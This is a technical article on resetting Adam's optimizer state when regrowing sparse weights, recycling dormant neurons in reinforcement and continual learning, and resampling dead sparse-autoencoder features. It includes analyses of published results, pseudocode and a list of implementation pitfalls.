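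A regrown weight starts at zero and has only 100 updates before the next pruning round removes the 20% of active weights closest to zero. Under a steady gradient, it moves 466α in that time with a cold start, but about 96α with a local step and ramp. The local step and ramp protect the network from the new weights, but may also cause more of them to be pruned before they become useful. This might be one reason the higher learning rate works well with the local step and ramp, since new weights would grow faster. Counting how many new weights survive the next round under each treatment would test this idea.

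### From single weights to whole units

The cold-start arithmetic is the same for a regrown weight as for each weight of a reinitialized unit. The effect on the network differs because a regrown weight joins a neuron that already works, whereas all of a reinitialized unit's weights are new.

Consider a neuron with 512 possible inputs, a density of 0.2 and an incoming weight vector of length one. About 102 of the weights are active, and each round replaces about 20 of them. At a learning rate of 0.001, ten cold-start updates under a steady gradient move each new weight by 0.055. If the combined movement is perpendicular to the existing weight vector, it turns that vector by about 14 degrees. The same ten updates would turn a fully reinitialized decoder column by 51 degrees, so the cold start can do more damage to a new unit's direction than to an established neuron's.

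Reinitializing an SAE feature may disrupt the rest of the network less than regrowing weights does. Regrown weights disturb live neurons that later layers depend on, so the loss spikes. A reinitialized feature changes the SAE's output only on inputs where it fires. If it fires rarely, a cold start could ruin its intended direction while barely affecting the total loss, so someone who looks only for loss spikes after resampling could miss the problem.

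Starting values also matter. A regrown weight can start at zero because the neuron's other weights keep the neuron active and give the new weight a gradient. A unit whose incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero receives no gradient and stays dead, so at least some of its weights must start at nonzero values. The gradient of an SAE feature's encoder row depends on its decoder column, and vice versa, so an oversized step in one changes the other's next gradient. A single regrown weight largely avoids this complication.

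The sparse training experiment also involved far more restarts. Replacing a fifth of the active weights every 100 steps for 20,000 steps makes the total number of replacements 40 times the number of active weights. Bricken and colleagues resampled dead features only four times in a million steps. The perplexity gain of more than two points reflects repeated disruption, so it can't be used to estimate the gain from an occasional unit reset.

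Xiao and colleagues came a little closer to testing whole units by pruning and regrowing blocks of weights in a billion-parameter model at density 0.1. The weights in each block shared a step count. With blocks of 32, training remained stable and perplexity was only about one point higher than with individual weights. This supports shared local counters, which take even less memory for whole units because each unit needs only one. But the regrown blocks still joined a working network, and the experiment did not test a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all new.

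ReLoRA, which Xiao and colleagues used as a baseline, restarts whole matrices. It trains small matrices whose product is added to the main weights. Periodically, it merges that product into the main weights, reinitializes the small matrices, and resets their optimizer state and the learning rate. Like SMET, it combines two changes to the optimizer, so we can't tell from its overall score what each contributes.

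When a network grows by copying a neuron, the optimizer state has a more natural starting value than it does for a dead unit given unrelated new weights, which has no parent to copy from. If each copy receives half of the original outgoing weights, the output stays the same and the gradients for each copy's incoming weights are half as large as before, so m should be halved and v divided by four. Halving m but leaving v unchanged would initially halve the steps. The gradients for the outgoing weights do not change, so their moments can be copied directly.

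## What reinforcement and continual learning show about recycled neurons

Researchers in reinforcement and continual learning restart whole neurons instead of single weights, which is closer to resetting an SAE feature. They do this to counter plasticity loss, in which a network trained on changing data gradually loses its ability to learn new tasks. Some have also reset Adam's state without changing the weights, which isolates the effect of its old running averages.

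### How plasticity loss appears

Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, trained a network on 2,400 versions of the same 10,000 handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a new way for each version. Accuracy fell during training even though the versions are equally hard, which shows that the network was losing its ability to learn. Over the last tenth of the versions, accuracy averaged 71 percent with SGD and 64 percent with Adam, while the best remedy in the comparison reached 85 percent with SGD and 89 percent with Adam. The number of neurons that no longer fired rose as accuracy fell.

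Changing targets seem to be the main trigger of dormancy. Sokar and colleagues trained a small classifier on 10,000 CIFAR10 images. The number of dormant neurons fell during training when the labels were fixed. When they shuffled the labels every 20 epochs, the number rose, with a jump at each shuffle. They used SGD with momentum, so neurons can go dormant without division by √v.

In reinforcement learning, the training targets change even while an agent plays a single game. DQN, a standard method, trains a network to predict the long-run score of each possible move. The target for a move is the immediate reward plus the highest score that a frozen copy of the network predicts from the next position. Every few thousand steps, the current network replaces the frozen copy, and all the targets change at once. The weights carry over, but Adam's averages still describe gradients of the previous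 objective.

### Resetting the whole optimizer

Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, tested whether those averages do harm. They trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on Atari games and set m, v and the step count to zero at every target change. The reset left the weights unchanged.

On 12 games with ten runs each, the resets raised the median score at every interval between target changes except the shortest, a single update. At that interval Adam uses only the latest gradient, so apart from the effect of ε it moves each weight by α, with the direction set by that gradient's sign. Resetting equally often but at random moments also helped, though less. In a test on 55 games, the agent with resets had higher mean and median scores than the standard one.

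They then reset the two moments separately. Resetting only m was not effective, resetting only v helped considerably, and resetting both worked best. They report these results only as learning curves, without final scores.

The different decay rates of m and v fit this pattern. After a target change, the old m fades within a few dozen updates, while 14 percent of the old v remains even after 2,000. The default interval between target changes is 8,000 steps. Asadi and colleagues describe these as gradient updates, but they may be game steps, which would make the interval only 2,000 updates at their setting of one update every four game steps. Either way, m is out of date for a small part of the interval and v for much of it.

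The paper does not specify whether the step count restarted in the runs that reset only one moment. If it did, resetting m alone would have caused bias correction to inflate the retained v, which needed no correction. Under a steady gradient, the hundredth step after the reset would then be 0.31α instead of α. Resetting m alone might have looked ineffective partly because these smaller steps slowed the agent's learning. If the count did not restart, resetting v alone would have caused a cold start, and the larger steps may have been part of the benefit.

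Asadi and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between m and the current gradient. It averaged 0.39 just before a target change and about zero just after, which they take as evidence that the old m contaminates the new average. But m includes a tenth of the latest gradient, and this overlap alone would give a similarity of 0.44 if the gradients were pure noise. The near-zero value suggests that they compared the new gradient with an m that did not yet include it, so the drop may come partly from how they took the two measurements.

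Resets also helped with RMSProp, although its v averaged over only about ten updates in these experiments, so old values couldn't slow learning for long. RMSProp has no bias correction, so each reset also causes a short burst of larger steps, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Resetting only the step count

Ellis and colleagues argued that zeroing the moments throws away useful information. Their method, Adam-Rel, keeps m and v at each target change and restarts only the step count. (They describe the earlier method as leaving the step count alone, but the algorithm that Asadi and colleagues printed sets it to zero.)

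In tests of DQN on ten Atari games, chosen to predict the median score over the full set, Adam-Rel scored 65.7 percent, ordinary Adam 28.8 percent and the full reset 23.5 percent. Each game had ten runs, and the scale puts random play at 0 percent and a human player at 100 percent.

Adam-Rel also did better than Adam with PPO, beating it on 33 of 55 Atari games. PPO collects a batch of play, makes a few updates on it (16 in these experiments) and then collects a new batch. The full reset did much worse than Adam, as expected when v has only 16 updates to build up before the next reset. Setting β₁ = β₂, which in theory limits the steps to α, did not improve on ordinary Adam.

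Ellis and colleagues designed Adam-Rel to handle sudden jumps in gradient size, which make ordinary Adam overshoot. In the survival game Craftax, they found that the gradient norm rose by only 29 percent under Adam and 45 percent under Adam-Rel after each new batch, and soon fell again. Even if every weight's gradient rose by 45 percent and stayed there, Adam's steps would be only about 40 percent larger than normal. Preventing overshoot is therefore unlikely to be Adam-Rel's main benefit.

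Adam-Rel also changes the effective learning rate. For the same gradients, restarting the step count multiplies the size of the first step by 0.32, the twelfth by 0.15, the hundredth by 0.31 and the thousandth by 0.80. The DQN agent made 250 updates between target changes, so its steps averaged about a third of their usual size. Ellis and colleagues compare this effect to a learning-rate schedule.

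The Adam-Rel paper tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which offsets much of the reduction in step size. For PPO on Atari, it used 0.002 with Adam-Rel and 0.00025 with Adam. After accounting for the step-count factor, Adam-Rel's steps began each batch at 2.5 times the size of Adam's and settled at about 1.2 times. Gradient clipping and a reward-estimation setting also differed between the two, so the PPO comparison does not isolate the effect of the step count.

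### Why the two results differ

The best treatment depends on how gradient size changes when the targets change. The table shows the size of the hundredth step after a target change, in units of α, when the new gradients are steady. By then the old m has faded.

| Treatment | Gradients 10 times smaller | Same size | 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Adam | 0.11 | 1.00 | 3.10 |
| Restart the step count only | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
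| Zero m and v, restart the step count | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the gradients grow sharply, both kinds of reset prevent the overshoot. If they shrink, only the full reset prevents starvation, and restarting the step count alone makes it worse. If they stay about the same size, the old v is still useful, and a full reset replaces it with an estimate based on a few noisy gradients.

The PPO results fit the last case. The gradients changed little and there were only 16 updates per batch, so keeping v was sensible. Rainbow's gradients may change more each time the target changes, which would explain why resetting v helped there. But neither paper measured gradient sizes around target changes in Rainbow or DQN, so this part of the explanation is untested.

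Tuning could also account for some of the disagreement. Asadi and colleagues used the same learning rate with and without resets. If that rate was too low, resets could have helped just by producing larger steps. Ellis and colleagues tuned each method, and their ordinary Adam agent did much better than the one in the earlier study. On the 12 games from that study, their full reset again did worse than Adam. Adam-Rel beat Adam on the average of the middle half of the scores but not on the median. They report that their full-reset scores broadly match the earlier ones, but the match is uncertain because the table they cite labels the column as Adam-Rel.

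The argument for keeping the moments doesn't apply to a reinitialized neuron. When the target changes, the weights stay the same, so the old moments may still describe them fairly well. A reinitialized neuron has new weights, so there is no reason to expect its old m to point in a useful direction, though its old v may still roughly indicate scale. For a neuron that has been dead for many thousands of updates, restarting only the step count has almost the same effect as a full reset.

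### Choosing which neurons to recycle

Continual backpropagation, ReDo and Self-Normalized Resets all replace individual neurons, but they choose them differently.

| Method | Which neurons it resets | When |
|---|---|---|
| Continual backpropagation | those with the lowest utility in their layer, a running average based on a neuron's activation and its weights | at a fixed rate |
| ReDo | those with average activity at or below a fraction τ of the layer's mean | at fixed intervals |
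| Self-Normalized Resets | those silent for unusually long compared with their own past gaps between firings | as soon as a neuron passes its limit |

All three methods draw new random incoming weights and set the outgoing weights to zero. ReDo's published algorithm resets nothing else. The paper does not specify what happens to Adam's m, v or step count, and its appendices compare starting weights, activation functions and selection rules but not optimizer states. Farias and Jozefiak likewise define a reset by the neuron's weights and bias. Anyone reproducing these methods with Adam should check how the released code handles optimizer state.

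The rule for selecting neurons affects how old their optimizer state is. Continual backpropagation replaces neurons at a fixed rate even if every neuron in the layer is still firing, so some of the replaced neurons may have received gradients in the latest update and have fresh moments.

The optimizer state of neurons that ReDo recycles can be fresh or old, depending on the settings. For Atari, Sokar and colleagues checked every 1,000 steps and mostly used τ = 0.1, which includes neurons that still fire. Even a neuron whose gradients stopped right after the previous check would keep 37 percent of its v after 1,000 updates. For simulated robots, they used τ = 0 and checked every 200,000 steps, so most recycled neurons had probably been inactive long enough for both moments to vanish. ReDo clearly improved performance on Atari but mostly just maintained it on the robots. The tasks and networks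 also differed, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of optimizer state.

Self-Normalized Resets gives each neuron its own waiting time. The method assumes that a neuron fires independently on each example with some probability, and resets it once the probability of such a long silence is at most η. With η = 0.01, a neuron that usually fires on one example in a hundred is reset after about 460 silent examples. In batches of 16, that is 29 updates, after which v still has 97 percent of its old value. A neuron that usually fires on one example in 10,000 is reset after about 46,000 silent examples, or 2,900 updates, when v has less than 6 percent of its old value. Keeping the optimizer state would therefore cause starvation in some neurons and overshoot in others within a single run.

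Farias and Jozefiak prove that a waiting time adjusted to each neuron's firing rate is best when the penalty for a late decision grows with that rate. A fixed waiting time is either too short for neurons that rarely fire or too long for ones that fire often. The same reasoning would apply to SAE features, whose firing rates differ by several orders of magnitude.

Their experiments also compare the three methods under SGD, which has no moments to handle, and under Adam. The scores below are accuracies over the last tenth of the tasks. In the first problem, the network memorizes new random labels for 128 CIFAR10 images. In the second, it learns to tell apart a new pair of ImageNet classes.

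| Method | Random labels, SGD | Random labels, Adam | ImageNet pairs, SGD | ImageNet pairs, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resets | 18% | 15% | 78% | 58% |
| Continual backpropagation | 96% | 33% | 84% | 82% |
| ReDo | 98% | 74% | 87% | 80% |
| Self-Normalized Resets | 99% | 98% | 89% | 85% |

On random labels, continual backpropagation and ReDo worked well with SGD but much less reliably with Adam. The standard deviation for continual backpropagation under Adam was 31 percentage points over five runs, so some runs must have learned the labels while others failed. Handling Adam's moments badly could cause such failures, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect because Adam also changes how ordinary neurons learn. On the shuffled digits, both methods did slightly better with Adam than with SGD.

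Restarting the ordinary step count is easier when a method resets a whole layer, because every weight in the layer's arrays is new and there are no mature weights to disturb. Asadi and colleagues mention earlier work by Nikishin and colleagues that reset entire layers together with their Adam statistics.

### Why zero outgoing weights delay learning

Sokar and colleagues compared zero and random outgoing weights for recycled neurons on five Atari games. Random weights gave lower scores, which they attribute to the sudden change in the network's output. Rescaling the new incoming weights to match the layer's active neurons made little difference.

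Zero outgoing weights avoid that disturbance but also block the first gradients to the incoming weights. Write h for the neuron's output, x for its inputs, u for its outgoing weights and δ for the gradients that reach the sums in the next layer. While the neuron fires, the gradients on one input are

```
for the outgoing weights u:   δ h
for the incoming weights:     (u · δ) x
```

When the outgoing weights u are zero, the gradient for the incoming weights is also zero, even though the neuron fires. The first update can therefore move only the outgoing weights, unless an old m is still moving the incoming ones. From the second update on, the incoming weights receive gradients, but these are proportional to u and therefore very small.

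At ReDo's learning rate of 0.0000625, ten steps of size α bring each outgoing weight to about 0.0006. A typical weight in a layer with 512 inputs is around 0.044, so the gradients for the incoming weights are about 1.4 percent of those of an established neuron. Keeping a recent v would therefore make the updates to the incoming weights too small.

Zeroing the moments while keeping the global step causes the opposite error. The outgoing weights go through the usual cold start. As these weights grow, the gradients for the incoming weights grow too, and v lags further behind. If δ and h stay constant and ε is negligible, the incoming weights reach steps of about 7.2α around update 22, close to the 7.27α limit that Akrout and Tweed proved. A local step count keeps the first few dozen steps near α, though later steps rise to about 1.5α because the gradients keep growing.

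ReDo's ε of 0.00015 would suppress much of this overshoot. If the gradients for an established neuron's weights were around 0.001, those for the recycled neuron's incoming weights would start at around 0.00001. ε would then limit the incoming weights' steps to about a tenth of α or less, so these weights would move very little until the outgoing weights had grown.

The dormancy score does not reflect this delay, because it depends on the neuron's activation and not on its outgoing weights. A recycled neuron with new random incoming weights can stop counting as dormant immediately while still contributing nothing, so a falling number of dormant neurons doesn't show that recycling worked. The size of the outgoing weights a few hundred updates later is a better check.

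### Dormant neurons that still receive gradients

A neuron with low activity can still be learning. *PRIME* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared activity with gradients in a PPO agent that controls three simulated drones providing phone coverage after a disaster. In the first hidden layer of the network that chooses actions, about 45 percent of the neurons counted as dormant, but only 17 percent had almost no gradient. So at least 62 percent of the dormant neurons were still receiving gradients. In the second layer, the figures were 30 percent dormant and 10 percent with almost no gradient.

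The moments of such neurons are probably up to date, although Qiu and colleagues did not measure them. Resetting one of these neurons discards both the progress in its weights and the averages that match them, so it is often better to leave the neuron alone.

PRIME resets a neuron only if both its activity and its gradients are low, and then clears Adam's moment estimates, m and v. According to the PRIME paper, clearing them temporarily raises the effective learning rate, as in a cold start. With a changing task, PRIME scored 72.6, compared with 58.1 without resets and 39.4 with resets based on activity alone. With a fixed task, the agent without resets did best, scoring 83.4 compared with 78.4 for PRIME.

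The gap between dormant and gradient-silent neurons depends heavily on the thresholds. A neuron counted as dormant if its activity was at most half the layer's average, but as gradient-silent only if its gradients were at most 8 percent of the average. Even if activity and gradients were perfectly proportional, many neurons would count as dormant but not gradient-silent. When Qiu and colleagues lowered the activity threshold to 5 percent, the method that ignores gradients scored about 69, close to PRIME. Using a threshold of zero, Sokar and colleagues found that removing dormant neurons did not affect an agent's performance. The gradient check therefore seems to matter mainly when the activity threshold is loose.

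The supplement also conflicts with the main text on how many neurons in the action-choosing layers had near-zero gradients in the agent without resets. The main text gives 10 to 17 percent, while the supplement gives 60 to 100 percent. If the higher figures are right, most of the gap could disappear.

The experiments are also narrow, covering one simulator, hidden layers of 32 neurons and two random seeds, with neuron measurements from only one seed. Changing the interval between resets from 200 to 211 updates lowered PRIME's score from 75.3 to 55.8, below that of the agent without resets. This sensitivity makes PRIME's advantage over ordinary training less convincing.

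None of the paper's tests varies the optimizer state. One test replaced the full reset with small random changes to the incoming weights and bias and scored 74.4, about the same as PRIME. The paper does not specify whether that version also cleared m and v. A direct test would select the same neurons and give them the same new weights in every run, varying only the moments and the step count.

Adam stores much of the information needed to tell these neurons apart. If a neuron's v is close to the layer's median, the neuron has received substantial gradients within roughly the last thousand updates, and a reset would interrupt its learning. If v is several orders of magnitude below the median, the neuron has probably received almost no gradient for thousands of updates. A program could check v before each reset with very little extra computation, though it would need a separate threshold for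 each layer.

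## Resampling dictionary features step by step

Resampling an SAE feature works much like recycling a neuron, except that the new weights come from the data instead of a random draw. The feature starts out pointing at an input that the SAE reconstructs badly. Oversized first steps can destroy that direction before the feature has learned anything, which is a greater loss than disrupting a neuron's random weights.

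### Anthropic's recipe

Bricken and colleagues resampled their dead features as follows.

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the features that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random sample of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead feature, draw an input with these probabilities, scale it to length one and use it as the new decoder column.
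5. Use the same direction for the encoder row, with 0.2 times the average length of the live features' encoder rows. Set the bias to zero.
6. Reset Adam's parameters for every weight and bias that changed.

Compared with no resampling and with resampling to ordinary random weights, this recipe lowered the loss and produced more features that were likely to be interpretable. Bricken and colleagues did not run rigorous ablations, so the evidence supports the recipe as a whole better than any single number in it.

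The 12,500-step window covers only the second half of each interval between resets. A new feature therefore has 12,500 steps to settle before inactivity counts toward classifying it as dead.

The sample of 819,200 inputs equals 100 training batches. A kind of input that occurs once in 100,000 would appear about eight times in the sample, whereas a single batch would usually contain none. Squaring the loss directs new features towards the worst reconstructions, since an input with twice the loss is four times as likely to be drawn. It also gives outliers great influence, as an input with 1,000 times the loss of every other input would receive more than half of the draws.

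Bricken and colleagues consider the short encoder row and zero bias crucial for making the new feature fire only weakly, and only on inputs similar to its seed (the input it was copied from). But the zero bias does little to make the feature selective, because a feature with zero bias fires on every input that has a positive dot product with its encoder row. If the data are centered, that is about half of all inputs.

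The short encoder row limits how much each new feature disturbs the reconstruction. Suppose 1,000 new features point in random directions in a 512-dimensional space, live encoder rows have length one, and the SAE previously reconstructed its inputs perfectly. The new features would then add squared error equal to about 8 percent of the input's squared length. With full-length rows, the added error would be 25 times as large, or nearly twice the input's squared length.

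A programmer could instead set the new biases from a sample of data, as Anthropic's later recipe in the Transformer Circuits Thread does at the start of training. This would make resampled features more selective from their first step.

### Loss spikes and divergence

Bricken and colleagues report that their procedure still causes sudden loss spikes, and that training diverges if resampling happens too often. A cold start could explain both. If they zeroed the moments and kept the global step count, the new weights could have taken steps of up to 6.6α, and steps could have stayed larger than normal for about 2,000 updates. Resampling more often than every 2,000 updates or so would then start a new burst of large steps before the previous one had ended.

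This is an inference, because Bricken and colleagues do not say whether they reset the step count. The new weights could also cause a spike even if Adam did not contribute to it, since features that fire on half of all inputs immediately disturb the reconstruction.

When the loss rises would distinguish the two explanations, because new weights raise it as soon as the program writes them, while a cold start raises it over the following dozens of updates. Measuring the loss on the same inputs before the overwrite, right after it, and after 20 updates would show how much each contributes.

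### A learning-rate ramp after resampling

Arthur Conmy, in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, tested a learning-rate ramp on SAEs for a one-layer language model. After each resampling, the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its normal value and rose back over 1,000 steps. The main measure was "loss recovered", the share of the language model's performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

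The ramp improved the loss recovered in SAEs with 131,000 features. The choice of new vectors mattered more, since replacing a version of Anthropic's method with ordinary random weights greatly reduced the loss recovered. Conmy also saw the number of active features per input jump after each resampling and soon fall almost to its old level, as one would expect from new features with zero biases.

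These were quick experiments, and Conmy stopped many runs early. The runs without a ramp after resampling also lacked one at the start of training, so part of the benefit may have come from the initial ramp. Conmy does not describe how the code handled Adam's state.

If the runs did have a cold start, the learning-rate ramp would have nearly removed it. Under a steady gradient, a 1,000-step ramp from a tenth of the learning rate keeps every step below about 1.3α, which makes it far more effective than the ten-step ramp used in sparse training.

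A ramp can also help by giving a feature time to encounter the inputs it should represent. In an unfavorable case, the sparsity penalty outweighs everything else and steadily pushes each encoder weight away from the seed. Suppose the row has 512 weights and a length of 0.2, and the learning rate α is 0.001, the rate Conmy gives for Anthropic's run. The feature stops firing on its seed once each weight has moved by about 11α.

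| Treatment | Updates until silent on its seed | Relevant inputs seen, if one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Global step | 3 | 0.2 |
| Local step | 12 | 1 |
| Global step and Conmy's ramp | 19 | 1.6 |
| Local step and Conmy's ramp | about 100 | about 8 |

The last column assumes batches of 8,192 inputs. With a cold start, the feature would probably die before any input of the kind it was meant for appeared in training. This calculation leaves out the reconstruction error, which would slow the decline if the feature were useful on other inputs too.

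Conmy's ramp also slows the live features, which lose the equivalent of roughly 450 full steps per reset. Applying the ramp only to the new features avoids this loss.

### Carrying out the reset

The pseudocode below gives each new feature a local step count and a ten-step ramp while still using the ordinary Adam optimizer. A local step count only rescales the update, so the code runs the usual Adam step and then shrinks the change to the recently reset weights.

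```
W_e: features × inputs      b_e: features      W_d: inputs × features
k[i]: local step of feature i      t: global step, at least 100

RESAMPLE(dead features)
  L = average length of the live rows of W_e
  for each dead feature i:
      x = input drawn by squared loss, without replacement
      u = (x − b_d) / ‖x − b_d‖
      W_d[:, i] = u
      W_e[i, :] = 0.2 × L × u
      b_e[i]    = 0

      set m and v to zero for W_e[i, :], b_e[i] and W_d[:, i]
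      k[i] = 0
      steps_since_fired[i] = 0
      reset any threshold or running average of feature i

TRAINING STEP
  recent = features reset within the last 5,000 steps
  save the current weights of the recent features
  take an ordinary Adam step
  for each recent feature i:
      k[i] = k[i] + 1
      c = √((1 − 0.999^k[i]) / (1 − 0.999^t)) / (1 − 0.9^k[i])
      c = c × min(1, k[i] / 10)
      weights of i = saved + c × (new − saved)
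  rescale the columns of W_d to length one
```

At the first update after a late reset, the factor c is 0.32 before the ramp is applied, which reduces the cold-start step from 3.16α to α. Without the division by 1 − 0.9^k[i], c corrects only v, so the steps start at 0.1α and the ramp is unnecessary.

The rescaling factor is exact only when ε is negligible. If the optimizer applies weight decay directly to the weights, the rescaling also shrinks the decay. A feature with zero bias fires immediately, so its counter can start at the reset. If the new bias is strongly negative, the counter should start at the first nonzero gradient instead.

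The pseudocode subtracts b_d from the seed because the encoder receives inputs with b_d subtracted. Bricken and colleagues do not mention this subtraction in their description. Skipping it would matter most when b_d is large, since every new feature would then share a large component.

### Common mistakes

Encoder and decoder matrices usually store features along different axes, so the example in AI Safety Foundation's documentation clears rows for the encoder and columns for the decoder. But some programs store the decoder the other way round. Pach, Karthik and colleagues' code for *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* includes a copy of the SAE library dictionary_learning, where a comment calls these mixed layouts a "major footgun".

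With 4,096 features and 512 inputs, clearing the optimizer's moments for row 37 of the decoder instead of column 37 would erase one input's moments for every feature, including the live ones. In a wide dictionary this mistake usually crashes the program, because most feature indices are larger than the number of rows. It can go unnoticed if all the dead features have low indices.

The AI Safety Foundation's reset function can also handle several SAEs trained together. It selects the first SAE by default, so a call meant for another would clear the wrong optimizer state if it didn't specify which SAE to reset.

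Other mistakes concern which weights the program changes and how it draws them:

- Clearing the whole matrix's moments gives every live feature a cold start. Setting the shared step count to zero as well avoids the large steps but still discards all the live features' averages.
- Creating a new weight matrix instead of editing the old one can leave the optimizer updating a matrix that the SAE no longer uses.
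- Mixed-precision training often keeps a separate full-precision copy of the weights. If the program overwrites only the low-precision copy, the next update restores the old weights.
- Two features with the same seed and zeroed moments receive the same gradients and may remain duplicates.

A published rule can cause the last problem. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) seeds each dead feature with the input in the current batch that has the largest reconstruction error. Taken literally, this gives all the dead features the same input. In the main architecture, the new features still differ because each is restricted to its own subset of dimensions, but the dense SAE used for comparison has no such restriction.

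Large runs may also split Adam's state across devices. If eight devices each hold 16,384 of 131,072 features, feature 50,000 is row 848 on the fourth device, counting features and rows from zero. If each device instead holds a full copy of the weights, all devices must draw the same seeds, or the copies will diverge.

### Optimizer state in low precision

The usual decay of v can fail in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format in which neighboring numbers differ by about 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Multiplying v by 0.999 changes it by only 0.1 percent, so ordinary rounding restores the old value. A feature that has been inactive for 12,500 steps would still have its full old v, and keeping it could make the new feature's updates too small. Clearing v explicitly avoids this.

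Eight-bit formats cause further problems because they usually store numbers in blocks that share a scale. Soon after a reset, the new feature's v is still tiny and could round to zero if its block also holds the larger values of live features. If v rounded to zero at every update while m did not, then with a global step count and a steady gradient, the steps would climb towards 32α.

Rounding the optimizer's moments can also make steps too small. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire found that updates to an SAE's learned activation thresholds, divided by the learning rate, averaged 1.04 with full-precision moments and 0.078 with quantized ones. Keeping full-precision state for the thresholds alone brought the number of active features per token close to its full-precision value, although this result comes from one seed and a shortened run.

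In the same experiments, 8-bit optimizer state raised the reconstruction error on rare, very large inputs to 23 times its full-precision level. Rounding the stored averages up or down at random, so that rounding errors average to zero, reduced this to 2.1 times. The SAEs used an auxiliary loss for dead features instead of resampling, so the experiments do not show how low-precision state behaves after resampling. Full precision is the safer choice for a method that zeroes moments during training.

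### Thresholds and other state to reset

Some SAEs have additional parameters for each feature. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes features that can take positive or negative values along one decoder direction. Two learned thresholds set a range around zero in which the feature stays off. Resampling such a feature replaces its direction, but its old thresholds were learned for the previous one.

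Wieciech and colleagues found that many of their SAEs at one site in the language model SmolLM3-3B collapsed during training. The reconstructions were sometimes worse than predicting the average activation. They then examined all the runs they had kept from that site. These runs all resampled dead features every 12,500 steps, but only some also reset the thresholds.

| SAEs at the unstable site | Thresholds reset | Collapsed | Degraded | Stable |
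|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 features | no | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 16,384 features | yes | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 32,768 features | no | 17 | 0 | 7 |
| 32,768 features | yes | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Within each width, these runs start with the same threshold and keep thresholds frozen for the same initial period. The smaller SAEs provide better evidence because the records for the larger SAEs with resets cover less than half the usual training length.

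The experiment was not designed to test threshold resets. Wieciech and colleagues later trained 12 new SAEs to investigate the collapse, but none used the resets, and all collapsed. At a stable site in another model, resetting the thresholds made no measurable difference. They recommend resetting thresholds by default, which seems sensible because it adds almost no overhead.

Adam may have contributed to the collapse, which typically began within about eight steps of the thresholds' release, after they had been frozen for 80,000 steps. If Adam received zero gradients during that time, every threshold would have had a cold start at once. But three SAEs whose thresholds were trained from the first step also collapsed, so a cold start cannot be the whole explanation. The training description does not cover Adam's moments for resampled features.

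Several other quantities can preserve information about the old feature:

- **Firing counters.** A counter that still records the old silence may mark the new feature as dead at the next check.
- **Averages of the weights.** Some programs evaluate a running average of the weights instead of the latest values. With a decay of 0.999, that average still contains 37 percent of the old decoder column after 1,000 steps.
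- **Activation averages.** Some SAEs use these to set each feature's sparsity penalty.
- **The largest v so far.** AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, divides by this value, which never decays. AI Safety Foundation's optimizer accepts the AMSGrad option, but its documentation describes resetting only the two running averages.

### Checking a reset

A bug in the treatment of dead features can go unnoticed when the finished SAE performs well. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes an implementation of ghost grads that mistakenly applied a ReLU before the exponential, so the encoder of a dead feature got no gradient when the input to the ReLU was negative. The SAEs were still quite good, and a reader pointed out the error only after their release.

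Some mistakes can be caught before training continues. The program can check that the reset left the live features' weights and moments unchanged, and that every moment of each resampled feature is zero.

The first update is the best test of the step count. With zeroed moments and a negligible ε, its size is the same for any nonzero gradient. Late in training, dividing each new weight's change by the learning rate gives one of the following values, if the change is measured before the decoder columns are rescaled.

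| First update divided by the learning rate | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| 3.2 | global step, with moments that are zero or have almost fully decayed |
| 1.0 | local step |
| 0.3 | global step with a ten-step ramp |
| 0.1 | local step with a ten-step ramp, or a local step for v only |
| different for each weight | recent moments still in place |

Over the next 1,000 steps, it helps to plot the typical update size of new and live features separately. The new features' updates should approach the size of the live ones within a few dozen updates. If they stay many times larger, the cause may be the step count or low-precision state. If they stay many times smaller, an old v may be shrinking them. The two groups need not match exactly, because new features fire more often at first.

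The loss and the number of active features should also return to roughly their earlier levels during these 1,000 steps. A smooth loss curve can miss problems in features that rarely fire, but the cosine similarity between each decoder column and its seed shows whether the feature has kept its direction. Some change is normal as the feature learns, but a sharp drop in similarity within the first 20 updates suggests the steps are too large.

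The last check is the share of resampled features that are dead again after one full window. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts no feature as dead until training has covered a full window of 10 million activations, a rule that also suits resampled features. If many die again even though their first updates had the right size, the cause is probably the data or the sparsity penalty. Saving a checkpoint before the reset makes it possible to repeat the same 1,000 steps with a different treatment.

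### What libraries and papers report

Published accounts of resampling usually describe the new weights in detail and Adam's state briefly or not at all. For example, *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* gives the dead-feature window and the source of the new weights but does not mention Adam's moments, while *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports resetting them.

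| Work | Moments | Step count | Learning-rate ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | reset | not specified | not mentioned |
| AI Safety Foundation | reset | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Conmy | not mentioned | not mentioned | 1,000 steps |
| *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* | reset | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
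| Mendoza-Smith | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |

None of these accounts specifies a local step count, unlike the documentation page *SMET* for sparse training.

The dictionary_learning copy released by Pach and colleagues can restart the learning-rate ramp at every resampling, though according to a comment this option is rarely used. It cannot be combined with a final decay of the learning rate without changing the code.

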